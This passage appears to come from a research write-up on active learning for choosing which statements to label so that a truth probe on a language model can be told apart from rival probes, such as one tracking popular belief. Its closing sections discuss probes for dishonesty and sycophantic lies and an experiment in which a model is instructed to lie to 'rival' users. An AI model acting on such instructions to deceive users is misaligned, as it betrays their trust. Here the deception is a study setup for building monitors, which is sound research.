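Negation-consistent labelings satisfy the first part whenever the pool contains every statement along with its negation, because each candidate then marks exactly half of the pool true and $c^* = 0$. The second part can still fail. In the example above, exactly one candidate marks each original statement true, and all but one mark each negation true. Moving from an original statement to a negation therefore changes the label under at least $N-2$ candidates, which makes the bound useless. Consistency under negation does not ensure that a few labels will be enough.

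The condition depends only on the candidates' votes, so anyone with a candidate list can check it without ground-truth labels. The search may still be fast if the condition fails. Mussmann (2018), in *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems*, proved that a weaker condition also keeps the number of labels proportional to $\log N$. It allows many candidates to change their vote between neighboring statements, as long as any group of them can be split by some other statement.

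Asking about several candidates at once can also reduce the number of answers needed. Nowak considers candidates that each mark a separate interval true, which again forces a search to test them one by one. If the search could instead ask whether the correct interval lies anywhere in the left half, $\log_2 N$ answers would be enough. The equivalent for statements is to ask whether every statement in a group is false. An expert may still have to check each one, so fewer answers don't necessarily mean less work.

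### Labeling at random

The usual way to validate a classifier is to label a random sample. If two candidates differ on a fraction $d$ of the pool, each random label has probability $d$ of separating them, so it takes $1/d$ labels on average. The probability that $k$ labels all miss the disagreement is

$$(1-d)^k \le e^{-dk}$$

T and H differ on 2% of the statements in the running example, so separating them takes 50 random labels on average. The chance that $k$ random labels all miss the disagreement is $0.98^k$, and getting that below 0.05, for 95% confidence, takes 149 labels. These figures allow the same statement to come up twice, and without repeats they are about 48 and 138. A person who can see where T and H disagree needs only one label, because they can choose a statement from that 2%.

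Samples much smaller than 149 are common in practice, and H would often match every label in one. With 30 random labels, the chance of this is 55%.

For $N$ candidates, suppose every rival differs from the intended labeling on at least a fraction $d$ of the pool. The probability that at least one of the $N-1$ rivals survives is at most the sum of their individual chances, $(N-1)e^{-dk}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure rate $\delta$ gives the number of random labels that is enough:

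$$k = \frac{\ln((N-1)/\delta)}{d}$$

For the six candidates in the running example, with $d = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 231 labels. This is too cautious, because it treats every rival as if it were as close to T as H is. S differs from T on half the pool and is usually ruled out after one or two labels. Adding up the rivals' actual chances of survival gives 149 labels again, so H alone determines how many are needed.

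Labeling only statements from the disagreement set also helps when neither of two candidates is perfect. Nowak shows that the chance of picking the worse candidate using $m$ random labels is less than $e^{-mg^2/2}$, where $g$ is the gap between their error rates on the statements being sampled. The candidates make the same mistakes on statements where they agree, so including those statements shrinks the gap. If they differ on 2% of the pool, restricting the sample to that 2% makes $g$ 50 times as large. If there are only 20 such statements, it is simplest to label them all.

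### Burns's estimate of the remaining bits

Burns guessed that one to three bits remain, which corresponds to two to eight candidates. He added that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

The table applies the formulas to these numbers. The random-label counts are for 95% confidence, assuming that every rival differs from the intended labeling on at least 2% of the pool.

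| Remaining bits | Candidates | Labels with perfectly even splits | Labels if each removes one rival | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 150 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 205 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 248 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 | 497 |

(The first figure for random labels is 150 and not 149 because the formula uses the approximation $e^{-dk}$.)

If even splits exist, Burns is right that ten bits would not be much worse than three. If they don't, the case in the last row could be hopeless. For random labeling, the number of candidates matters less than how close the nearest rival is. Going from two candidates to 1,024 only about triples the number of labels needed, while halving $d$ doubles it.

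The figure of 1,023 labels applies only when the rivals are very close to the intended labeling. If each rival differs from it on a separate 2% of the pool, there can be at most 50 rivals, and 50 labels are enough to rule them all out.

Roger's estimate was higher than Burns's. He pointed out that combinations of his 20 perpendicular probes were often good probes too. If each of the 20 can be included or left out, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, so identifying the right one takes at least 20 bits instead of the four or five needed to choose among 20 probes. Burns's objection to counting directions also applies here, since many combinations may give the same labeling.

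A very long list of labelings doesn't necessarily require many labels either. In the earlier example, 30 reversible groups of beliefs gave over a billion labelings, but someone who knows the groups can label one statement from each and finish after 30 labels, which is also the lower bound. Discovering the groups would be the hard part.

### Infinitely many candidates

A probe's weights can take any real values, so a family of probes contains infinitely many candidates and $\log_2 N$ is infinite. But a fixed pool has only finitely many possible labelings. For a pool of $m$ statements, the family can produce at most on the order of $m^V$ labelings, where $V$ is the family's *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way.

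The number of labels needed depends heavily on how many dimensions the probes use. If they use only the top three principal components, they can produce at most about 332 million labelings of 1,000 statements, so the lower bound is 29 labels. If they use all 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J's activations, they may be able to produce almost every labeling, in which case identifying the right one requires labeling nearly the whole pool.

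Even in two dimensions, a search can require every label. Dasgupta places all the examples on a circle and considers every labeling that a straight line can produce. A line can cut off any single point, so the family includes the labelings $L_0$ to $L_m$ from before, and some targets require all $m$ labels. Most targets require fewer, and if every labeling that a line can produce is equally likely, the average is only of order $\log m$. Other families require many labels even on average.

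Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a rule in 1994 that works without a list of candidates. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, describe it as an algorithm that goes through the statements in random order. If all the remaining candidates agree on a statement's label, the algorithm skips that statement, because the label is already certain. If any two disagree, it requests the label and removes the candidates that got it wrong.

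One can check whether probes in a family disagree on a new statement by trying to fit the earlier labels twice, once with that statement marked true and once with it marked false. If both fits succeed, the family still contains probes that match the earlier labels but classify the new statement differently.

In the example with 1,001 cutoffs, the rule selects a statement for labeling only if its score falls between the highest known false statement and the lowest known true one. For a cutoff near the middle, it needs about 14 labels on average. Generalized binary search needs 10, and random labeling needs about 667 because it has to pick both statements next to the cutoff by chance.

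### The disagreement coefficient

How well the Cohn–Atlas–Ladner rule works depends on how fast the disagreement set shrinks. The *disagreement coefficient*, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures this. Let $B(r)$ be the set of candidates that differ from the intended labeling on at most a fraction $r$ of the pool, and let $\text{DIS}(B(r))$ be their disagreement set. The coefficient is

$$\theta = \sup_{r > 0} \frac{P(\text{DIS}(B(r)))}{r}$$

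where $P$ is the fraction of the pool that the set covers. A large $\theta$ means that candidates can each be nearly right and still, between them, disagree about much of the pool.

For the cutoffs, $\theta$ is about 2. Cutoffs that misplace at most 1% of the statements can lie on either side of the correct one, so together they disagree with it on 2%. The running example also has a $\theta$ of 2, because S and not-S each differ from T on half the pool, and those halves together make up the whole pool. For $L_0$ and its rivals on 1,000 statements, $\theta$ is 1,000, because each rival is wrong about only 0.1% of the pool but their errors together cover all of it.

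The formula for random labeling explains why $\theta$ controls the number of labels. After $t$ statements, the algorithm knows the correct label of each one, either because it asked or because all the candidates agreed. With high confidence, any candidate that is still consistent with them differs from the intended labeling on at most about $\ln(N/\delta)/t$ of the pool. The disagreement set therefore covers at most $\theta\ln(N/\delta)/t$, and this is also the chance that the next statement needs a label. Adding up these chances over $n$ statements gives roughly

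$$\theta \,\ln(N/\delta)\, \ln n$$

Labeling examples at random would require labels for all $n$. For the 1,001 cutoffs with $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this expression gives about 137 labels, nearly ten times the true average. The expression is better for seeing how the number of labels grows than for deciding how many to collect.

For infinite families, Wiener and colleagues give a bound that replaces the number of candidates with the VC dimension. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of labels among the first $n$ statements is at most about

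$$c\,\theta\left(V\ln(e\theta) + \ln\frac{\log_2(2n)}{\delta}\right)\log_2(2n)$$

Here $c$ is an unspecified constant, and $\theta$ is computed only over values of $r$ above about $V/2n$. Random labeling usually needs at least about $1/\epsilon$ labels to get the error down to $\epsilon$. They also prove that, in such cases, the Cohn–Atlas–Ladner rule reduces this number to a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ exactly when $\theta$ grows no faster than a power of $\log(1/r)$ as smaller values of $r$ are included.

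Probes on high-dimensional activations may not meet this condition at any useful accuracy. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, and data spread uniformly over a sphere in $D$ dimensions, $\theta$ is within a factor of four of the smaller of $\pi\sqrt{D}$ and $1/r$. With 4,096 dimensions, $\pi\sqrt{D}$ is about 201. If differences of 2% matter, $1/r = 50$, so $\theta$ is close to its maximum and the bound doesn't guarantee that fewer labels are needed than with random labeling. With three dimensions, $\pi\sqrt{D}$ is only about 5. These figures are only suggestive, because real activations are not spread uniformly over a sphere, but they are a good reason to narrow down the directions before labeling.

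### Any disagreement versus the most even split

The Cohn–Atlas–Ladner rule and generalized binary search both avoid requesting labels that can be inferred, but only generalized binary search selects the most informative of the remaining statements. Hanneke describes rules like Cohn–Atlas–Ladner as "mellow" because they distinguish only between informative and uninformative statements. They request a label for a statement on which one candidate in a thousand differs from the others just as readily as for one that divides the candidates in half.

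This hardly matters in the running example, because only three candidates remain after the first label and every disagreement is one against two. The mellow rule usually uses three labels, though it has to go through about 50 statements to find one that separates T from H.

The choice of which statements to label matters a great deal when the list is longer and uneven. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates and a pool of 1,000 statements. Ten of the statements each split the candidates in half, independently of one another, and on each of the other 990, a different incorrect candidate differs from all the others. Generalized binary search needs labels for only the ten statements that split the candidates in half. The Cohn–Atlas–Ladner rule goes through the statements in the order they arrive, and most of the early labels remove only one candidate each, so it needs about 190 labels on average.

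*Query by committee*, which Freund, Seung, Shamir and Tishby analyzed in 1997, lies between the two. It also goes through statements in the order they come, but it draws two of the remaining candidates at random, in proportion to their weight, and uses a label only if those two disagree. If candidates with a share $p$ of the weight label a statement "true", the two disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is also the share of the weight that a label would remove on average. In the example with 1,024 candidates, a first pass through the pool would use labels on roughly five of the ten good statements and two of the other 990. According to Hanneke, Freund and his coauthors showed that the method needs exponentially fewer labels than known results give for random labeling, provided that the information gained per label stays above some positive constant.

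The mellow rule is still used because it requires less computation. Checking for any disagreement takes only two fits. Finding the most even split requires knowing how much weight lies on each side, and for a continuous family of probes that means estimating volumes in a space with one dimension for each of the probe's parameters. Query by committee avoids calculating these volumes, but it still needs a way to draw candidates at random from those that remain.

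Langford and Schapire (2015), in *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning*, criticize earlier practical methods for requesting a label almost everywhere that two good classifiers disagree. Their algorithm gives each statement in the disagreement set its own probability of being labeled and keeps those probabilities as low as it can while still comparing the classifiers reliably. When one candidate is perfect, their bound on the number of labels is of order $\theta\ln(N/\delta)$, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. This is similar to the estimate for the mellow rule, but they also give an example where their algorithm does substantially better than earlier practical ones.

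These approximations are unnecessary if the list is as short as Burns expected, because a computer can count the votes on every statement in the pool and pick the statement with the most even split.

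## Scoring examples when votes are graded and labels can be wrong

Counting votes is enough when every candidate answers "true" or "false" and every label is correct. But probes output probabilities, and even careful experts sometimes mislabel an example. Disagreement between graded votes can be measured in several reasonable ways, and when labels can be wrong, a single label can't permanently rule out a candidate.

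### Three scores

Suppose candidate $i$ gives a statement the probability $p_i$ of being true and has weight $w_i$, with all the weights adding up to 1. The simplest score, *summed pairwise distance*, adds up the gaps between the candidates, taking each pair once:

$$\sum_{i<j} |p_i - p_j|$$

*Vote entropy* measures how undecided the candidates are as a group. It takes their weighted average, $\bar p = \sum_i w_i p_i$, and calculates

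$$h(\bar p) = -\bar p \log_2 \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p)$$

This is 1 bit when the average is 0.5, and 0 when the average is 0 or 1. (Some versions round each probability to a yes-or-no vote first.)

*Expected information gain* subtracts the uncertainty within each candidate's own answer:

$$h(\bar p) - \sum_i w_i\, h(p_i)$$

If the expert says "true" with probability $p_i$ when candidate $i$ is right, this is the average amount by which a label reduces the uncertainty about which candidate is right.

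The table gives the scores for four equally weighted candidates, A to D.

| Statement | A | B | C | D | Summed distance | Vote entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| All unsure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One dissenter | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Same answer, different confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

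Vote entropy ranks the statement on which every candidate outputs 0.5 as highly as the statement on which the candidates split evenly. Labeling the first statement cannot separate the candidates, because they all make the same prediction. The other two scores correctly give it zero.

With yes-or-no votes, equal weights and error-free labels, all three scores are highest for the example that splits the candidates most evenly, which is also the one generalized binary search picks. If a share $p$ of the candidates label an example "true", the summed distance is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and the other two scores both equal $h(p)$. Both expressions increase as $p$ approaches $1/2$.

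Summed distance is also an approximation to information gain in more complicated cases. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, wanted to find the best of many language models whose answers are free text. Nobody can add up an information gain over every possible answer, so they approximated it using the similarity $s_{jk}$ between the answers of models $j$ and $k$. Their method, Select-LLM, labels the question that minimizes

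$$\sum_j\sum_k w_j w_k s_{jk}$$

If the only answers are "true" and "false", and $s_{jk}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, minimizing this sum is the same as maximizing $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the share of the weight on "true". This is Dasgupta's formula for the average share of the weight that a correct label removes.

### Differences that change the choice

The last statement in the table has a positive score on every measure, although all four candidates label it true. A label would shift some weight between the confident candidates and the less confident ones, but this would not help choose between labelings. The confidence may not mean much, because the CCS loss rewards extreme probabilities whether or not the evidence justifies them. Rounding the votes before scoring brings all three scores to zero.

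*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) gives some experimental support for counting only such differences. It compares several measures of uncertainty for choosing which examples to label when training a classifier. The most effective measure tracked disagreement about the most likely label and ignored other differences between the predicted probabilities.

Rounding does not solve the problem of near-duplicates. Suppose the candidates are two noisy copies of T and two noisy copies of H, all with equal weight. Both copies of T label one statement true, and both copies of H label it false. On a second statement, one copy of T and one copy of H assign "true", and the other two assign "false". The two statements are tied on all three scores, but labeling the second cannot help us choose between T and H.

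The remedy is to calculate the information gain for the decision itself. Adding up the weights within each group and averaging the group's votes gives 1 bit for the first statement and 0 for the second. Someone has to group the copies beforehand, which is difficult for labelings as similar as T and H.

### Updating on labels that may be wrong

Let $e$ be the probability that a label disagrees with the right candidate. This can happen because the expert made a slip or because the right candidate, although the best available, is wrong about that statement. Instead of eliminating candidates, each label then changes their weights:

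$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{Z}\, w_i \times \begin{cases} 1-e & \text{if candidate } i \text{ matches the label} \\ e & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $Z$ makes the new weights add up to 1. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses this update with a single error rate for all examples.

In the running example, suppose T, H and S remain with equal weights, and someone labels a statement on which T differs from the other two. If $e = 0.1$ and the label agrees with T, T's weight rises from 33% to 82%, while H and S fall to 9% each. A later label can still reverse this. If every candidate that disagreed with a label were eliminated instead, the right candidate would have only a $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ chance of remaining after ten labels.

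When two candidates disagree on a statement, labeling it multiplies the odds in favor of the candidate that matches the label by $(1-e)/e$. The next table shows how many labels it takes on average for one of two candidates that start with equal weight to reach at least 95% of the weight. It assumes that errors are independent and that the candidates disagree on every labeled statement.

| Error rate | Factor per label | Required lead in matching labels | Average number of labels |
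|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 4 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4 | 9.3 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 8 | 37 |

As $e$ approaches 50%, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$. At 40%, the average number needed is more than the 20 statements on which T and H differ, so in many cases the expert would run out of useful statements. A second opinion on the same statement helps only if its errors are independent of the first opinion's errors.

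Errors also raise the lower bound for longer lists. Even on a perfectly even split, a label provides at most $1 - h(e)$ bits, which is 0.53 bits at a 10% error rate. Narrowing 1,024 equally likely candidates down to one therefore takes at least about 19 labels on average instead of 10. (This is also why the even split in the first table has an information gain of 0.53, since votes of 0.9 and 0.1 amount to yes-or-no votes with a 10% error rate.)

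### Training candidates to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, which finds the candidate labelings and then chooses which examples to label. The method is for training data that leave the task ambiguous. For example, if every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, a classifier can get every photo right using only the ground. The label of a cow in a desert would show whether the task is to recognize the animal or the background.

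DivDis trains a neural network with several output heads, each a separate classifier. The first loss term trains every head to fit the labeled data. A second penalizes the mutual information between the heads' predictions on unlabeled data, so that one head's prediction is little help in guessing another's. DivDis penalizes mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement because a head could disagree with another by reversing the other's predictions while relying on the same features. A third, optional term penalizes a head for putting nearly every unlabeled example in one class.

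After training, DivDis ranks the unlabeled examples by summed pairwise distance. Someone labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photos of waterbirds and landbirds, using a training set in which the background always matched the type of bird. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. In this test and a similar one with photos of celebrities, DivDis with 4 additional labels outperformed two other methods that used 128. One method added the extra examples to ordinary training, and the other retrained the network's last layer on them. In another test, which paired images of digits with images of vehicles, one label was enough to pick the better head.

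Most of the benefit came from having different candidates to choose from. On the bird photos, Lee and colleagues used labels to choose between two independently trained networks and reached 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. Both networks had probably learned the background, in which case no choice of labels could have helped. Even with randomly chosen labels, DivDis needed far fewer labels than the two competing methods.

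These results provide little evidence of how good the score is, because the experiments normally used two heads. With more heads, taking the top few examples at once could be wasteful, since they might all separate the same two groups. Recalculating the scores after each label avoids this.

Unlike a search for uncorrelated probes, DivDis penalizes overlap without forbidding it, but it might still have trouble finding H. If half the statements are true under each labeling, T and H share 0.86 bits of information out of a possible 1, while T and S share none, so the penalty is lower if the second head learns S rather than H. In the tests, the two features disagreed often enough in the unlabeled data for the heads to separate them. Finding H this way would probably require a pool with many more popular misconceptions.

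### Choosing among existing models

Other methods try to find the most accurate model in a fixed list of trained models. *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (Karimi, Gürel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Model Picker, which processes examples one at a time, choosing immediately whether to request each label. It gives more weight to models with fewer estimated errors. For a yes-or-no task, the probability of requesting a label is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the weight held by models that predict "yes". This probability has a minimum that shrinks over time, except when all the models predict the same label, in which case it is zero.

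Selecting disputed examples creates a bias when no model is perfect, because a model may do well on them and badly elsewhere. Model Picker corrects for this by dividing each observed error by the probability $q$ of requesting that label. An error on an example with $q = 0.05$ therefore counts as 20 errors, to account for similar examples that nobody labeled. The minimum probability limits how large these multipliers can get.

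On ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 classes, Model Picker identified the best of 102 models with 90% confidence after requesting labels for 13% of the stream. The best competing method needed about 2.5 times as many labels, but only 1.2 times as many on a dataset for detecting emotions in text.

Okanovic and colleagues' Model Selector chooses examples from a pool that is available from the start. It uses the Bayesian update above and repeatedly selects the example with the highest expected information gain for labeling. They compared it with other methods on 18 collections containing more than 1,500 models in total. To find the best model in every trial, it needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competitor. When a model within 1% of the best accuracy was good enough, the results ranged from 72% fewer labels to 24% more.

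The choice of $e$ matters. If the best model is 90% accurate, the obvious choice is 0.1, but Okanovic and colleagues found that this could put too much weight on early labels. They suspect that using one error rate for everything is too simple. They instead treated the models' majority vote as the correct label, simulated the whole procedure with different values of $e$, and kept the value that worked best. This value was within 0.01 of the one they would have chosen using the real labels.

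On Drift, a dataset of gas-sensor readings that change over time, the simulation gave $e = 0.5$. Labels then have no effect on the weights, and the choice of examples becomes random. This is a sensible fallback when the models' disagreements are uninformative, but it does not reduce the number of labels needed.

Select-LLM extends this approach to language models. On 23 datasets, it needed between 14.9% and 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest competitor to identify the best model. On six of them, though, labeling the questions with the least agreement did better at first, for up to 16% of the labeling budget. This early stage matters most to someone who can get only a few labels. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for streams that also considers how evenly the weight is spread over the models. It needed up to 72% fewer labels than competing methods.

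### CODA

Model Selector usually starts by giving every model the same weight. Before anyone provides a label, CODA (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025, *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*) uses the models' agreement as evidence about which ones are accurate.

For each example, CODA adds up the probabilities from all the models and takes the class with the highest total as the consensus label. It then compares each model with this consensus. The matrix $\hat M_{c,c'}$ counts how often the model predicts class $c'$ when the consensus is class $c$. CODA turns it into starting values

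$$\theta_{c,c'} = \frac{\beta_{c,c'} + \alpha \hat M_{c,c'}}{\tau}$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.5$ by default. These values act like a number of examples already seen. The constant $\beta_{c,c'}$ is 1 where the model and the consensus match and $1/(C-1)$ elsewhere, with $C$ the number of classes. By itself, $\beta$ would give every model an accuracy of 50% on each class.

CODA treats these matrices as uncertain and calculates the probability that each model is the most accurate. Call this set of probabilities $P_{\text{best}}$, its entropy $\mathcal{H}(P_{\text{best}})$, and its value after a hypothetical label $c$ for example $x$ $P_{\text{best}}^{c}$. CODA labels the example that maximizes

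$$\mathcal{H}(P_{\text{best}}) - \sum_c \hat\pi(c \mid x)\, \mathcal{H}(P_{\text{best}}^{c})$$

where $\hat\pi(c \mid x)$ is the estimated probability of the label, based on the models' predictions. The score is the expected information gain about which model is best, so CODA does not spend labels on measuring the exact accuracy of models that are clearly worse. After each real label, it adds 0.01 to the appropriate entry of each model's matrix. The standard Bayesian update would add 1, but Kay and colleagues found smaller steps more stable.

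The evaluation of CODA covered 26 image and text tasks, with more than 3,500 models in total. CODA found a model within 1% of the best accuracy using fewer than 25 labels over half the time, and fewer than 100 labels over 80% of the time. The main measure was cumulative regret, the accuracy lost by using the selected model instead of the best one, added up over the first 100 labels. CODA had the lowest cumulative regret on 18 of the 26 tasks.

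CODA's worst result was on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, where its regret was 6.1 times that of random labeling. After 50 labels it had selected a model within 0.4 percentage points of the best, but after 100 it had selected one that gave every sentence the same answer and was 56 points worse than the best. CODA assumed the two classes were more balanced than they were, which made this model look better. A pool of statements that are mostly true or mostly false could cause the same problem.

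Kay and colleagues also tested which parts of CODA mattered by removing or replacing them. Removing the consensus prior significantly increased regret in the early stages. Replacing information gain with vote entropy usually made the results worse, but sometimes improved them. As with DivDis, the choice of score seems to matter less than the information the system starts with about the candidates.

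### Whether these results carry over to truth

Consensus is a good starting point when models make different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. When most of the candidates make the same mistake, the consensus includes it too, which makes it a bad starting point. For example, if most of them follow human belief, the consensus is H.

In the running example, suppose the consensus matches H on all 1,000 statements, half of them true, and T differs on 10 in each half. For statements whose consensus label is "true", H starts with values of 102 for correct answers and 2 for errors, while T starts with 100 and 4. Correct labels for all 20 disputed statements add only 0.1 to the relevant entries in each half. CODA would still choose H, because H's estimated accuracy would be 98.0% and T's 96.2%.

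This uses $\hat M$ as a count, as in the published formula. Scaling each of its rows to sum to 1 would weaken the prior so much that one disputed label could put T ahead. Anyone using CODA for this purpose should therefore check how many labels it takes to outweigh the consensus.

Equal starting weights are safer, even if the list contains many copies of H. With nine copies of H and one of T, T starts with 10% of the weight. If $e = 0.1$, three correct labels on disputed statements raise this to 99%. Removing duplicates would help further. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) does this for decision trees, keeping only one tree from each group that divides the data the same way, so duplicates cannot dominate the vote.

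We also learn little about unreliable labels from the experiments. They generally used a benchmark's stored labels in place of an expert and defined the best model as the one that matched those labels most often, so errors in the stored labels counted as correct. Durmazkeser and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a reliable source of labels and do not cover noisy or biased feedback. Bias would be worse than noise, because if the labelers share a misconception, every additional label increases the system's confidence in H.

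Another difference is that these systems usually treat a nearly best model as a success. If popular misconceptions made up less than 1% of the pool, H would count as nearly best under the 1% standard, so a system could meet that standard without distinguishing what is true from what people believe.

### Ambiguous and unlearnable examples

Candidates may disagree because a question is hard or has no clear answer. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight ways of choosing training examples for models that answer questions about images. Across five models and four datasets, these methods did little or no better than choosing examples at random, and in some cases did worse.

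To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues recorded how much probability a model gave to each correct answer during training and how much this varied. For 25–30% of the examples, both numbers were low, meaning the model never learned the answer. Many of these questions required reading text in the image or knowing something the image did not show. Others were ambiguous, such as "what is on the shelf?" when there were several objects on it. The researchers call these groups *collective outliers*. The selection methods, including the one based on expected information gain, chose many examples from these groups early on.

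When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the half of the pool with the lowest combined confidence and variability, the selection methods became two to three times as efficient as random choice. Removing less of the pool helped less. These results support their explanation, but removing examples this way is not a practical remedy because it requires the correct answers for the whole pool. The researchers suggest training a separate classifier to recognize such examples, or having the model abstain on them.

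When the aim is to choose between fixed candidates, a question doesn't have to be learnable to be useful, as long as the right candidate answers it correctly. But if no candidate contains the answer, their votes are guesses and the label favors one of them by chance. If the question is ambiguous, the label may be arbitrary. In both cases, the error rate for that question is close to 50%.

This suggests using a separate error rate for each statement. An even split with a 40% error rate provides 0.03 bits of information. A 90–10 split with a 10% error rate provides 0.21 bits, seven times as much. A clear statement that only one candidate labels differently can therefore be more informative than an unclear one that divides the candidates in half.

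*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) tested this approach on image data for which an oracle gave the exact amount of uncertainty due to ambiguity and the exact amount that more labels could remove. Choosing examples by the second amount improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by entropy, and needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same intermediate accuracy. The approach is harder to carry out on real data, where both amounts have to be estimated.

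Choosing examples by estimated information gain can fail badly. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) compared expected information gain, entropy and random choice on a dataset of emotions, with three runs of each. Information gain selected too many examples from rare classes and its accuracy collapsed, while the other two methods remained stable. The paper attributes this partly to choosing examples in batches without making sure that the examples in a batch differed from one another.

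Disagreement among people can also be used to estimate ambiguity. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that entropy is unsuitable when people can legitimately give different answers. One alternative it describes is to predict how much annotators will disagree about each example, then look for examples where that prediction differs most from the model's uncertainty. For anchors, the useful examples would be those on which the candidates disagree but qualified experts would agree.

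Asking two experts is a simpler check. If each is independently wrong 10% of the time, they agree on 82% of statements, and only 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. This requires twice as many answers, and someone has to discard or investigate the other 18% of statements.

The wrong filter could remove the statements that separate T from H. Ordinary people often disagree about popular misconceptions, so a filter based on their disagreement would discard some of the best anchors. The filter that Karamcheti and colleagues used could also discard them. If a model consistently labels a misconception as true, it gives the correct answer a low probability throughout training, so the statement looks like an outlier.

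No disagreement score can find a mistake that all the candidates share. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates a related problem with a classifier that has learned a misleading correlation and is confidently wrong about a large region of examples. A method that selects uncertain examples for labeling never selects any from that region. Finding such mistakes requires labeling some examples on which the candidates agree.

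## Contrast cases that separate truth from the expected answer

The scores in the previous section rank existing examples, so they help little if the pool contains few examples on which truth and its main rival differ. The alternative is to write such examples. A *contrast case* is an example chosen or built so that two named candidates label it differently.

### Designing a contrast case

The first step is to name the rival labeling and write down what it predicts. The imitation labeling H, for instance, predicts popular belief, so it differs from T wherever most people are mistaken. Statements fall into four kinds, depending on whether they are true and whether most people believe them. The numbers come from the running example and assume that each labeling marks half the statements true.

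| | Most people believe it | Most people reject it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Common knowledge (490) | Unpopular truth (10) |
| False | Popular misconception (10) | Recognized falsehood (490) |

A good set of anchors includes both statements that people get right and statements that they get wrong. Only the 20 statements that people get wrong can rule out H, but T and not-H both give the opposite label to H on all 20, so labeling every one of them would leave T and not-H tied. One label on a statement that people get right breaks the tie. Each group should also contain both true and false statements. Popular misconceptions, for example, are all false, so a labeling that marks everything false gets them all right.

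Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, give an example of what happens when probes are trained on only one kind of case. They asked a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user would expect false statements, and counted a true statement made under this prompt as a lie. Their intended labeling is therefore honesty relative to the user's expectations, not factual truth, but the same reasoning applies. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these prompts and on a set of sycophantic lies. A probe trained only on the dishonest-person prompts scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. A probe trained on all the types of data together did well on each.

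### Perfect aliasing

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied cases where truth and a rival agree on every example used to train a probe, and called this *perfect aliasing*. The probe may be measuring either one, and its training labels cannot show which.

The experiments use a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes from trial to trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1. Jayabahu records four labels for each trial:

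| Label | Meaning | If the user is an ally | If the user is a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The answer the game calls for | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the letter for that answer is alphabetically first (0) or second (1) | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The answer the model actually gives | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The changing code separates action from token, even among ally trials. With a fixed code, a probe could do well just by detecting the character the model is about to write. But no number of ally trials can separate truth from action, because the rules always require a truthful answer in those trials.

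Suppose someone trains one probe to predict truth and another to predict action, using only ally trials. The training labels are identical, so the two probes are identical too. Now apply this probe to rival trials. Let $s_1$ be its score on a random rival trial whose secret bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one whose secret bit is 0. Counting ties as half, its AUROC for truth is

$$P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

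On rival trials, action is always the opposite of truth, so the two groups trade places and the AUROC for action is

$$P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

Either $s_1$ is larger, $s_0$ is larger, or they are equal, so the two AUROCs add up to 1. If a probe scores 0.1 as a truth detector on rival trials, it scores 0.9 as a detector of the answer the game calls for. A score far below chance is therefore not evidence that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

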